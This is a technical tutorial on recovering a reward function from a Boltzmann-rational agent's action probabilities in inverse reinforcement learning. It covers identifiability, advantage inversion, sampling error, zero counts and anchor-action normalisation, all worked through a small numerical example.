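# Recovering a reward function from a softmax over optimal Q-values

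## The agent, its optimal Q-values and its action probabilities

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as determining the reward an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. The reward may be of interest in itself, for instance in modelling how an animal learns or how a poker opponent values money, or it may be a means of copying a skill. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example, because few people could write down how a driver should trade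 off everything that matters on a road, but a competent driver can demonstrate it. The name now covers both the problem and the methods for solving it, as Arora and Doshi (2018) point out in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Any solution needs an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward, which the literature calls a behavioural model. The simplest assumption is that the agent always acts optimally, but this leaves the reward badly underdetermined. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. An agent that makes mistakes can be more informative if its mistakes follow a known pattern. If it makes an error less often the more value the error loses, the frequency of an error carries information about the size of the loss. The agent here follows this pattern. It knows its environment, computes the ordinary optimal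 value of each action, and then chooses an action at random, with higher probability for actions of higher value.

### Rewards, returns and optimal values

The environment is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions with random outcomes. It has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state s' for each state s and action a. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s,a,s') to every transition. Rewards are discounted by a factor γ, strictly between 0 and 1, so a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. Some states may be terminal, in which case an agent that enters one stays there forever and receives zero reward from then on. Terminal states represent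 the end of an episode in a process that formally never stops. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up.

Authors differ on what a reward may depend on. Ramachandran and Amir let it depend on the state alone, and many others on the state and action. Here it may also depend on the next state, and for an agent planning in one fixed environment this makes no difference, because all that enters its calculations is the expected reward

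r(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s')],

the mean of R(s,a,s') over the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add an important warning: R and r are equivalent only relative to one particular transition function. If the transition probabilities change, two rewards that used to have the same mean can come apart.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal state value V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over the available actions. The two satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

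Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V*(s')], with V*(s') = max_b Q*(s',b).

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, assuming the agent makes the best choice there. Q* appears on both sides of this equation, but each reward has exactly one Q* that satisfies it, because the right-hand side is a contraction. When the right-hand side is applied to any two guesses at Q*, the distance between the results is at most γ times the distance between the guesses.

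One more quantity will do a lot of work later. The optimal advantage is

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. Its size is the expected return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards.

### A small environment

This example uses γ = 0.9. The agent starts in state s0, where action L leads to state x and action R leads to state y, both with reward 0. State x has two actions, each of which gives reward 1 and ends the episode. At y, action 1 gives reward 0.8 and ends the episode. Action 2 gives an average reward of −4 and ends the episode in terminal state t1 or t2, each with probability 1/2.

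Working backwards gives the optimal values. Nothing follows the actions at x and y, so their Q-values are just their expected rewards: 1 and 1 at x, 0.8 and −4 at y. The best the agent can do is therefore V*(x) = 1 and V*(y) = 0.8. One step earlier,

Q*(s0,L) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Q*(s0,R) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

So L is the better choice, by 0.18. The −4 does not affect the optimal Q-values at s0, because an agent that acts optimally at y never takes action 2.

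### The Boltzmann-rational agent

A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its optimal Q-value:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)).

This way of turning a list of numbers into probabilities is called the softmax function. The positive number β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. The agent's choice approaches uniformly random as β approaches zero, and gets closer to always being the best action as β grows. Every action has positive probability at any finite β.

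The ratio of two probabilities is easier to read than the formula itself:

π(a|s) / π(b|s) = exp(β [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)]).

The action probabilities in a state depend only on the differences between that state's Q-values. Subtracting V*(s) from each of them leaves those differences unchanged, so Skalse and colleagues can write the same policy as a softmax over advantages.

With β = 1 in the example, the 0.18 difference between the Q-values at s0 makes the odds in favour of L exp(0.18), or about 1.2 to 1, so the agent chooses L with probability 0.545 and R with probability 0.455. At x the two actions tie, so each has probability one half. At y the Q-values differ by 4.8, so the odds against the blunder are about 120 to 1.

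| State | Action | Leads to | r(s,a) | Q*(s,a) | A*(s,a) | π(a\|s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | L | x | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.545 |
| s0 | R | y | 0 | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.455 |
| x | 1 | end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x | 2 | end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | 1 | end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9918 |
| y | 2 | t1 or t2 | −4 | −4 | −4.8 | 0.0082 |

The agent's Q-values assume that it will act optimally from the next step on, but it will not. When it evaluates R at s0, it values state y at the full 0.8. Yet at y it takes the bad action with probability 0.0082, and that action is worth 4.8 less than the good one, so its average return from y is about 0.761. R is therefore worth about 0.685 to this agent, but it acts as though R were worth 0.72. The agent allows correctly for chance in the environment, since Q* averages over next states, but it does not allow for its own future noise.

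A soft-optimal agent, also called a maximum-causal-entropy agent, instead applies the softmax to Q-values that solve the soft Bellman equation. This equation replaces the best next value, max_b Q(s',b), with a smoothed maximum, (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q(s',b)).

The Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents are easy to confuse because both policies have the form exp(βQ) divided by a sum. They differ only in which Q they use. Most of the earlier theory concerns the soft-optimal agent. Skalse and Abate report that previous work on how far a policy determines its reward had covered optimal and soft-optimal agents but not Boltzmann-rational ones. More recently, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends identification results for the soft-optimal agent from finite environments to much more general state and action spaces.

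### Where the model came from

Two papers introduced the Boltzmann-rational model to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007 for different reasons, neither of which was evidence that anyone behaves as the model describes.

Ramachandran and Amir treated an expert's actions as Bayesian evidence about the reward, starting with a prior distribution over rewards and updating it on what the expert does. This requires a likelihood, the probability of seeing a given action if a given reward were the true one. They assumed that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and that its policy does not change over time. Actions with a higher Q* should then be more likely, and greater confidence in the expert's competence should strengthen this effect. They made the likelihood of a state and action proportional to exp(α Q*(s,a)), where α expresses confidence in the expert and plays the part of β. They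 justified the exponential form only by saying that it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". Their experiments used two simulated experts that were not built to follow this form. One was a learning algorithm that they stopped short of the optimal policy, and the other maximised reward over a limited number of steps ahead.

Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, used the softmax for a computational reason. Their method gradually adjusts the parameters of a reward until the resulting policy matches the expert's. A policy that always takes the best action doesn't work for this, because it stays the same as the parameters change, then switches abruptly when a different action becomes best. They therefore needed a smooth map from Q* to a nearly greedy policy, meaning one that nearly always takes the action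 with the highest value. The softmax is one such map, and they used it in their experiments. For them, β controls how closely the smooth policy approximates the greedy one, and the method need not assume that the expert makes mistakes.

None of this makes the model a bad one. Skalse and Abate call it a form of noisy optimality, which seems fair, and they also point out that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard models. The mathematics of recovering a reward depends on the agent actually following the softmax, but not on where the softmax came from.

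### When two rewards count as the same

Even if we know the agent's exact action probabilities in every state, we cannot determine a unique reward function, because two kinds of change to the reward leave those probabilities the same.

Potential shaping picks a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces R(s,a,s') with

R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential must be zero at terminal states. Otherwise, an agent in a terminal state s would receive a reward of −(1−γ)Φ(s) at every step, but terminal states give no reward by definition. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced the transformation in 1999 and proved that it never changes which policies are optimal.

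In the example, let Φ(x) = 1 and let Φ be zero everywhere else. The reward for entering x from s0 rises from 0 to 0.9, and the reward for leaving x falls from 1 to 0. The agent gets its reward earlier, but reduced by the discount factor, so Q*(s0,L) is still 0.9. Both Q-values at x drop from 1 to 0, so the agent still chooses each action there with probability 1/2. An observer who sees only the probabilities cannot tell whether the agent is rewarded for entering x or for leaving it.

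Successor-state redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues write as S'-redistribution, is any change to R(s,a,s') that leaves every expected reward r(s,a) unchanged. For example, the blunder at y has an average reward of −4, which could come from −4 in both terminal states, from 0 in t1 and −8 in t2, or from any other pair with the same mean. The agent plans with the mean, so it behaves the same way in every case. Redistribution also includes any change to the reward of an impossible transition. Action L never leads from s0 to y, so R(s0,L,y) could be a million without any effect. If rewards depended only on the state and action, there would be nothing to redistribute.

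For a fixed environment, discount factor and β, a policy determines the reward "up to" a set of transformations T when any two rewards R1 and R2 produce the same policy if and only if some transformation in T turns R1 into R2. The "if" means that no transformation in T changes the policy. The "only if" is a much stronger claim, that no other change to the reward leaves the policy the same. Here T consists of two kinds of change and every combination of them. All the rewards that give the same policy under a stated model of the agent form a reward class. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a Boltzmann-rational agent, this class contains exactly the rewards that potential shaping and successor-state redistribution can produce from any one of its members.

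Scale is not on that list, which is an advantage over assuming perfect optimality. Neu and Szepesvári remark that an optimal policy stays optimal when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant, so an observer of a perfect agent cannot tell mild preferences from intense ones. In the example, though, doubling every reward raises the gap at s0 from 0.18 to 0.36 and the probability of L from 0.545 to 0.589. The observer must know β to infer the scale from the probabilities. An agent with doubled rewards and β = 0.5 would behave exactly like the original, because rewards and β affect the probabilities only through their product.

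## From action probabilities to Q-values up to a constant in each state

Recovering the reward starts with undoing the softmax. Taking the logarithm of a Boltzmann-rational agent's action probabilities gives

log π(a|s) = β Q*(s,a) − log Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)).

The last term sums over every action in the state, so it has the same value for each a. Moving it to the other side and dividing by β gives

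Q*(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + c(s), where c(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q*(s,b)).

An observer who knows β and the action probabilities can calculate the first term but not c(s), which depends on the Q-values. At s0 in the example, the log probabilities are −0.607 for L and −0.787 for R. The true Q-values, 0.9 and 0.72, are each 1.507 higher. Adding any other number to both logs would give Q-values that produce the same action probabilities.

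Nothing else about the Q-values in a state remains open. To see why, suppose that Q(a) and Q(a) + g(a) are two sets of Q-values for the same state, where g might differ between actions, and that both give the same probabilities. Dividing one softmax formula by the other and rearranging gives

exp(β g(a)) = Σ_b exp(β [Q(b) + g(b)]) / Σ_b exp(β Q(b)).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so g(a) must be the same number for every action. Conversely, a constant g leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between Q-values. Skalse and colleagues prove this as a lemma. A state with k actions has k − 1 free probabilities, because they must sum to one, which matches the k − 1 independent differences between its k Q-values.

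The proof treats each state separately, so each state has its own unknown constant. This is why both Q-values at x could drop from 1 to 0 in the earlier shaping example while the two actions stayed equally likely.

The inversion works for any policy that gives every action positive probability because, as Skalse and Abate point out, such a policy is always the softmax of some Q-function, and every Q-function comes from some reward. An observer therefore gets an answer even for an agent that isn't Boltzmann-rational, with no sign that the assumption is wrong. Even so, Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, whatever the exact form of the noise. Their result doesn't guarantee that the sizes of the differences between Q-values are correct.

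### Fixing the constant with the best action

The optimal advantage A*(s,a) does not involve the unknown constant. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, the action with the highest Q-value is also the most probable one, and therefore

V*(s) = (1/β) log max_b π(b|s) + c(s).

Subtracting this from the expression for Q*(s,a) cancels c(s):

A*(s,a) = (1/β) log [π(a|s) / max_b π(b|s)].

With β = 1, the advantages at s0 are 0 for L and log(0.455/0.545) = −0.18 for R. At x the two probabilities are equal, so both advantages are 0. At y the advantages are 0 for action 1 and log(0.0082/0.9918) = −4.8 for action 2. These values, calculated from the action probabilities alone, match those in the first table.

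Skalse and colleagues reach the same formula by a more general route, on the way to their proof about which rewards remain possible. They consider an agent that applies the softmax to the advantages of some base policy π0, which need not be optimal. An advantage under π0 compares an action with the average value of acting according to π0, so the advantages in each state must average to zero when π0 supplies the weights. This condition fixes the constant:

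A_π0(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) − E_b[(1/β) log π(b|s)], with b drawn from π0.

An observer has to know π0 to use this formula. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, π0 is an optimal policy, and the observer can find one from the data by choosing the most probable action in each state. The average on the right then becomes (1/β) log max_b π(b|s), which gives the advantage formula above.

Ties between actions don't cause a problem. At x, both actions have log-probability log(1/2), so the average is log(1/2) whether the observer chooses a base policy that always takes action 1, always takes action 2, or mixes them in any proportion.

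The choice of base policy matters when the policy is not optimal. Averaging over the agent's own noisy choices at s0 would give advantages of 0.082 and −0.098. These are still 0.18 apart, but for an agent that values each state by its best action, they should be 0 and −0.18. The error would carry over into the reward, because calculating a reward means comparing values in different states.

### When β is unknown

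The formula divides by β, so an observer who uses the wrong β gets every advantage wrong by the same factor. Suppose the observer assumes β = 2 in the example, when it is really 1. The loss from choosing R at s0 comes out as 0.09 instead of 0.18, and the loss from the blunder at y as 2.4 instead of 4.8. The loss at y is still about 27 times the loss at s0.

Skalse and Abate show that a mistake about β multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. They also prove that no other misspecification of the Boltzmann-rational model is guaranteed to preserve that ranking. The true β may depend on the reward in any way, but it must be a single number for the whole policy. If the agent had β = 2 at y and β = 1 elsewhere, an observer who assumed 1 throughout would infer a loss of 9.6 from the blunder at y, 53 times the loss from the wrong turn.

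More observations of the same kind don't help, because only the product of β and the reward affects the probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, for soft-optimal agents, the signs and ordering of value differences survive, but their sizes have meaning only if the scale is set some other way. One known loss would set it. If the observer learned independently that the blunder at y loses 4.8, the log-odds of 4.8 against it would imply β = 1, and the observer could then calculate the losses in every other state.

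### Sampling error

In practice, the observer has to estimate the action probabilities, most simply by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the agent takes action a on n_a visits to a state and action b on n_b visits, the estimated log-ratio of their probabilities is log(n_a/n_b).

A small error in an estimated probability changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the probability, so the same error matters more for a rare action. Adding up the sampling variances of the two frequencies, and allowing for the fact that one tends to be low when the other is high, gives

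variance of log(n_a/n_b) ≈ (1/p_a + 1/p_b)/n,

where p_a and p_b are the true probabilities. Replacing np_a and np_b with the observed counts turns this into 1/n_a + 1/n_b. Medical statisticians use the same rule for comparing two groups of patients, where, as *Bias caused by sampling error in meta-analysis with small sample sizes* sets out, the estimated variance of a log odds ratio is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. To get the variance of an advantage, the observer divides by β².

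With 1,000 visits to y, the variance is about (123 + 1)/1,000, so the standard error is 0.35 on a gap of 4.8. Almost all of the variance comes from the blunder, which the agent makes about eight times in 1,000 visits. Collecting those visits takes about 2,200 episodes, because the agent goes to y less than half the time. With 1,000 visits to s0, the standard error is 0.064. Relative to the gap, however, the error is smaller at y (about 7%) than at s0 (about 35%).

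When a state has two actions, the formula shows how the precision depends on the agent. Write g for β times the gap between the two Q-values. The odds in favour of the better action are exp(g), and substituting the two probabilities gives

1/p_a + 1/p_b = 2 + exp(g) + exp(−g).

For large g, the number of visits needed for a given precision therefore grows exponentially with the size of the loss. A standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 visits at s0 and more than 12,000 at y. A noisier agent would make the blunder more often, but dividing by a small β magnifies the error, so more noise isn't always better for the observer. For a given gap, the standard error in units of reward is smallest when g is about 2.4, or odds of about 11 to 1. No single β gives this value of g at both states. With β = 1, the agent errs too rarely at y and too often at s0 for the loss to be estimated efficiently at either.

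*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* contains a more general version of this result, an upper bound on the error in the recovered reward for soft-optimal agents. For these agents, the first step is also to estimate log π. The part of the bound that comes from estimating the policy is proportional to 1/√p, where p is a lower limit on the action probabilities, so the bound is weak for an agent that almost always takes the same action.

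Estimated log-odds also have a small bias. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* gives its leading term for an event of probability p as −(1 − 2p)/(2np(1 − p)) when observations are independent. With 1,000 visits to y, this bias overstates how bad the blunder is by about 0.06 on average. The standard correction adds 1/2 to both counts, which removes the leading term. If the agent blunders 8 times in 1,000 visits, the correction reduces the estimated gap from 4.82 to 4.76, a small change compared with the standard error of 0.35.

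### Actions that never appear

With fewer visits, the agent may never make the blunder. The probability that it avoids the blunder on all 100 of 100 visits is 0.9918 to the power of 100, or about 44%. If that happens, the blunder's estimated probability is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the formula gives an infinite loss for an action whose true loss is 4.8.

Economists have the same problem when they estimate demand. In the standard logit model, a consumer chooses the option with the highest utility, which is the sum of a mean that all consumers share and a random personal component. If the mean utility of buying nothing is set to zero, a product's mean utility is the log of its choice probability minus the log of the probability of buying nothing. This is the same softmax inversion, except that the reference option is buying nothing instead of the best action.

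Gandhi, Lu and Shi (2023), in *Estimating demand for differentiated products with zeroes in market share data*, examined sales records from a Chicago supermarket chain. Depending on the product category, between 24% and 59% of the weekly records for individual products in individual stores showed no sales. The paper explains why a large sample may not solve this. If the expected number of purchases of a product is c, the probability of seeing none is about exp(−c), however many customers the store has. A bigger market that also offers more obscure products can therefore have as many zeros as a smaller one. Likewise, a large set of demonstrations can still have many zeros if it is spread over many states. At y with 100 visits, c is about 0.8, and exp(−0.8) is close to the 44% above.

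Leaving out the unseen actions also causes error. In demand estimation, a product with a low expected utility tends to appear in the data only when something unobserved has made it unusually popular, so the remaining records are a biased sample. Gandhi and colleagues found severe bias in simulations even when zero sales were not very common. In the supermarket data on canned tuna, their method's estimates of how strongly demand responds to price could be more than twice as large as those from dropping the zeros. In inverse reinforcement learning, leaving out an action also leaves its reward unestimated, even though its absence is evidence that it is bad.

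Smoothing keeps the action by adding a small number to every count. Clipping replaces any estimated probability below a chosen floor with the floor itself, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* recommends it for keeping the estimates stable. Both give a finite answer, but when the count is zero the answer depends heavily on the number that the observer picks. For 100 visits to y without a blunder, the possible estimates include:

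| Treatment of the zero count | Estimated gap at y |
|---|---|
| None | infinite |
| Add 1 to each count | 4.62 |
| Add 1/2 to each count | 5.30 |
| Add 0.01 to each count | 9.21 |
| Clip at 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Clip at 0.001 | 6.91 |

Some of these estimates are close to the true 4.8 only by luck. A blunder that lost 20 would almost certainly produce the same zero count, and therefore exactly the same estimates. Adding 1/2 is a well-justified way to reduce bias in counts that are not too small, but it can't supply information that a zero count lacks.

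Statisticians are wary of these fixes for the same reason. Gandhi and colleagues report that demand estimates can be extremely sensitive to the number added, with little guidance on how to choose it. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) replaces zero market shares in canned tuna data from the same chain with values from 10^−5 down to 10^−20. For all of these values, its tests reject a condition that the usual large-sample standard errors depend on, so those standard errors may be misleading too. In medical statistics, *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that confidence intervals are sensitive to the size of the added term.

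A bound represents the evidence better than a single number here. If the agent makes no blunder in 100 visits, the 95% upper confidence limit on the blunder's probability is about 3%, so the gap is at least 3.5. The data give no upper limit on the gap. Gandhi and colleagues develop this idea for demand estimation. They assume a minimum expected number of sales, derive upper and lower bounds on the average of the inverted demand, and combine these with the information from products that do sell. In their simulations the method worked well even when 95% of the observations were zeros. The method depends partly on the assumed minimum, since without one a rare choice could be arbitrarily unattractive.

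A fitted classifier uses information from other states. The observer trains it to predict the agent's action from the state, then uses the classifier's probabilities in place of frequencies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows any classifier that outputs probabilities. If the agent never blunders at y but sometimes makes a similar mistake in similar states, the classifier can give the blunder a sensible positive probability. In a large or continuous state space, the agent may never visit the same state twice, so the observer needs some method of this kind.

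However, a classifier can predict actions very well and still give poor advantage estimates. Suppose it gives the blunder a probability of 0.004 instead of 0.0082. Its average log-likelihood at y, the usual measure of fit, falls by only about 0.002 per visit, but the estimated gap rises from 4.8 to 5.5. A classifier too simple to represent the agent's policy will also make errors that more data won't remove.

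Estimating action probabilities from counts, with 1/2 added to each count, works better when there are few states and many visits to each, because it requires no assumptions about which states are similar. A classifier works better when there are few visits per state. With either method, an observer should treat the estimated loss from an action that never appears in the data as a lower bound.

### Mistaking the best action near a tie

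The advantage formula depends on the most probable action, so it may seem fragile when two actions are almost equally good. With 100 visits to s0, the agent has about a 16% chance of taking R more often than L, in which case the observer will identify the wrong action as best.

This does little harm, because the formula uses only the largest log-probability, which changes continuously. If every estimated log-probability is within ε of the truth, so is the largest one, and every advantage is within 2ε/β of its true value. Where the best action switches from L to R, the two log-probabilities are equal, so it makes no difference which one the observer subtracts. If the agent chooses R 52 times and L 48 times, the estimated advantages are 0 for R and −0.08 for L, instead of −0.18 and 0. The estimated gap is wrong by 0.26, or 1.3 standard errors, which is ordinary sampling error. Picking the wrong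 action adds no further error. The observer can also estimate the log-probability of the most probable action more precisely than any other.

When the two actions are tied, the estimates will usually show a small preference for one of them. With 100 visits to x, the estimated advantage of the other will average about −0.16 instead of 0. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to x.

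Small errors in the advantages matter much more if the true advantages are tiny. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous model of the agent, two rewards can produce almost identical policies even though they are as different as possible on a measure that ignores scale. Their proof uses rewards very close to zero. If every reward in the example were 100 times smaller, the gap at s0 would be 0.0018 and the standard error after 1,000 visits would still be 0.063, so the observer would do little better than chance at telling which action the agent prefers. Skalse and Abate expect such rewards to be unlikely in practice, and suggest requiring the reward to have some minimum size.

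## From Q-values to a reward that reproduces the behaviour

If an observer knew the optimal Q-values, finding the reward would take one line of algebra. Rearranging the Bellman optimality equation gives

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max_b Q*(s',b)].

The expected reward of an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In the example, R at s0 has a Q-value of 0.72 and leads to y, where the best action is worth 0.8, so its reward is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. The blunder at y ends the episode, so its reward equals its Q-value of −4.

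Planning goes the other way, from rewards to Q-values, and takes much more work. The simplest method starts with a guess at Q* and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. Reducing the error a thousandfold can take 66 passes when γ = 0.9 and 688 when γ = 0.99. Going from Q-values to rewards takes one pass. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on this difference. Ramachandran and Amir's original algorithm solves a planning problem for every candidate reward, and there can be thousands of candidates. Bajgar and colleagues propose candidate Q-values instead and calculate the reward from those.

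The rearrangement works for any table of Q-values that is zero at terminal states. If we define r by the formula above, the table satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for r. That equation has only one solution, so the table is the optimal Q-function. Skalse and colleagues use this to show that Q* and the expected reward determine each other. Knowing Q* would therefore determine the reward up to successor-state redistribution, which changes the rewards for individual next states but keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same.

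### A free number for each state

The observer doesn't know Q*, only the advantages. To fill the gap, let v(s) be any guess at the optimal value of state s, with v equal to zero at terminal states. The corresponding Q-values are

Q(s,a) = v(s) + A*(s,a).

The best action has an advantage of zero, so the largest of these Q-values in state s is just v(s). Putting this into the rearranged Bellman equation gives the hard-max inversion:

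r(s,a) = v(s) + A*(s,a) − γ E[v(s')].

The name refers to the ordinary maximum in the Bellman equation, as opposed to the smoothed one that a soft-optimal agent uses.

Whatever v the observer picks, this reward reproduces the behaviour exactly. To check, add the discounted value of the next state to the reward:

r(s,a) + γ E[max_b Q(s',b)] = v(s) + A*(s,a) − γ E[v(s')] + γ E[v(s')] = Q(s,a).

So Q satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for r, and because that equation has a unique solution, Q is the optimal Q-function for r. The optimal state value is therefore v, and the optimal advantages are the A* that the observer started with. Applying the softmax to those advantages reproduces the observed policy.

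Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the corresponding result for soft-optimal agents, with (1/β) log π(a|s) in place of the advantage. An agent that never makes mistakes gives a similar formula but much less information. According to *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the rewards that fit such an agent have the form v(s) − γE[v(s')], with v again free, minus an arbitrary non-negative penalty for each action the agent never takes. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, these penalties are the losses that the observer has already read off the action probabilities, so only v remains free.

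Cao and colleagues count the remaining degrees of freedom in a way that also applies here. With n non-terminal states and k actions in each, there are nk expected rewards. The policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one value of v for each non-terminal state. The example has six expected rewards, three independent probabilities and three unknowns: v(s0), v(x) and v(y). Terminal states add no unknowns because v must be zero there, just as a potential must.

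The choice at s0 shows why behaviour can't determine v. The agent prefers L to R by 0.18. L could give 0.18 more immediate reward, with x and y equally valuable, or both actions could give the same immediate reward, with x worth 0.2 more than y, which discounting reduces to 0.18. Any mixture of the two would also fit. The agent's choice depends on the sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, so it doesn't show how much comes from each.

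Replacing v with v − Φ adds γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to the expected reward, which is potential shaping. Choosing v therefore amounts to choosing a potential, and Skalse and colleagues prove that no other expected rewards produce the same policy. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) also starts from a Boltzmann policy over Q* and solves the Bellman equation for the immediate reward. Its claim that the result is the true reward if the demonstrations come from such a policy is too strong. The method can find a reward that produces the right action probabilities, but many others do too, and identifying the true one requires information about v from another source.

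### Using the advantage as the reward

The easiest choice is v = 0 in every state. The inversion then reduces to r(s,a) = A*(s,a), so the advantage is a valid reward. In the example, R has a reward of −0.18, the blunder has a reward of −4.8, and every other action has a reward of 0.

Planning is trivial under this reward because every state has an optimal value of zero, so an optimal agent can compare actions by their immediate rewards alone. The observer doesn't need the transition probabilities either, since they enter the inversion only through E[v(s')], which is zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* makes the same point about soft-optimal agents, for whom the log-probabilities are already a valid reward with a value of zero everywhere. A classifier that predicts such an agent's actions has in effect solved the inverse problem, as long as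 any reward in the class is acceptable.

Any reward in the class is good enough for comparing policies in the same environment. Potential shaping changes the value of a given starting state by the same amount under every policy, so the change cancels when we subtract one policy's value from another's. Consider a policy that always goes from s0 to y and then always blunders. Under the true reward, its value is 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6, which is 4.5 below the optimal 0.9. Under the advantage reward, its value is −0.18 + 0.9 × (−4.8) = −4.5, which is also 4.5 below the optimal value, now 0.

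The advantage reward depends on where each action leads in this environment, so it can mislead if actions start to lead somewhere else. It is also hard to interpret, because it gives the same reward for finishing at x as for finishing properly at y, though the true rewards are 1 and 0.8.

### Knowing the reward for one action

An observer who wants the true reward needs some outside knowledge of it. Economists usually assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, the anchor action. Write a0 for the anchor action, which may be a different action in different states. Applying the hard-max inversion to a0 and rearranging gives

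v(s) = r(s,a0) − A*(s,a0) + γ E[v(s') | s,a0].

The observer knows everything here except v. There is one such equation per state, so together they form a linear system with as many equations as unknowns:

(I − γP_a0) v = r_a0 − A_a0,

where P_a0 is the matrix of transition probabilities under the anchor actions, and r_a0 and A_a0 list their rewards and advantages. The system always has exactly one solution, because the right-hand side of the equation for v(s) is a contraction when γ is less than 1. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the same argument for soft-optimal agents, following a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. In their version −(1/β) log π(a0|s) takes the place of −A*(s,a0).

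An agent that always took the anchor action would collect the anchor rewards but lose value whenever another action was better. In the equation, the optimal value is the discounted sum of those rewards, with the discounted losses added back.

Suppose the observer knows that L pays 0 at s0, that action 1 pays 1 at x, and that action 1 pays 0.8 at y. All three happen to be best actions, so their advantages are zero. Then v(x) = 1, v(y) = 0.8 and v(s0) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The inversion now gives the other three rewards:

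r(s0,R) = 0.9 − 0.18 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0

r(x,2) = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1

r(y,2) = 0.8 − 4.8 − 0 = −4.

These are the true expected rewards. The blunder would also work as the anchor at y, since −4 + 4.8 = 0.8.

However, the choice of anchor matters when the probabilities are estimated. If the anchor is the best action, its advantage is zero and v(y) has no sampling error. If the anchor is the blunder, v(y) has the same standard error as the gap at y, which is 0.35 after 1,000 visits. The inferred reward for R then has a standard error of at least 0.32, which is larger than the difference between L and R. An anchor that never appears in the data gives an infinite v. Errors can also build up along a path. If every anchor's advantage is wrong by up to ε, v can be wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε when γ = 0.9. Episodes in the example last only two steps, which limits the error to 1.9ε.

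Anchors are easiest to justify when one option is to do nothing. *Deep PQR* (2020), which introduced a neural-network method based on anchor actions, points out that a firm usually earns nothing from not selling a product or not entering a market. In John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, the anchor is replacement, and Kang specifies its cost as part of the model instead of estimating it from behaviour.

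Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. This is true for behaviour in one environment. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) notes that any anchor action and anchor reward are compatible with the optimal policy. But this also means that behaviour can never show that an anchor is wrong. If the aim is to learn what the agent is actually rewarded for, the anchor reward is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

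To see what a wrong anchor does, suppose the observer believes that action 1 at y pays 0 instead of 0.8, but has the other two anchors right. Then v(y) = 0, and the inferred reward for R rises from 0 to 0.72. The missing 0.8 reappears one step earlier, reduced by the discount factor. All three of these rewards produce the same action probabilities:

| State | Action | v = 0 everywhere | Correct anchors | Wrong anchor at y |
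|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s0 | R | −0.18 | 0 | 0.72 |
| x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| y | 2 | −4.8 | −4 | −4.8 |

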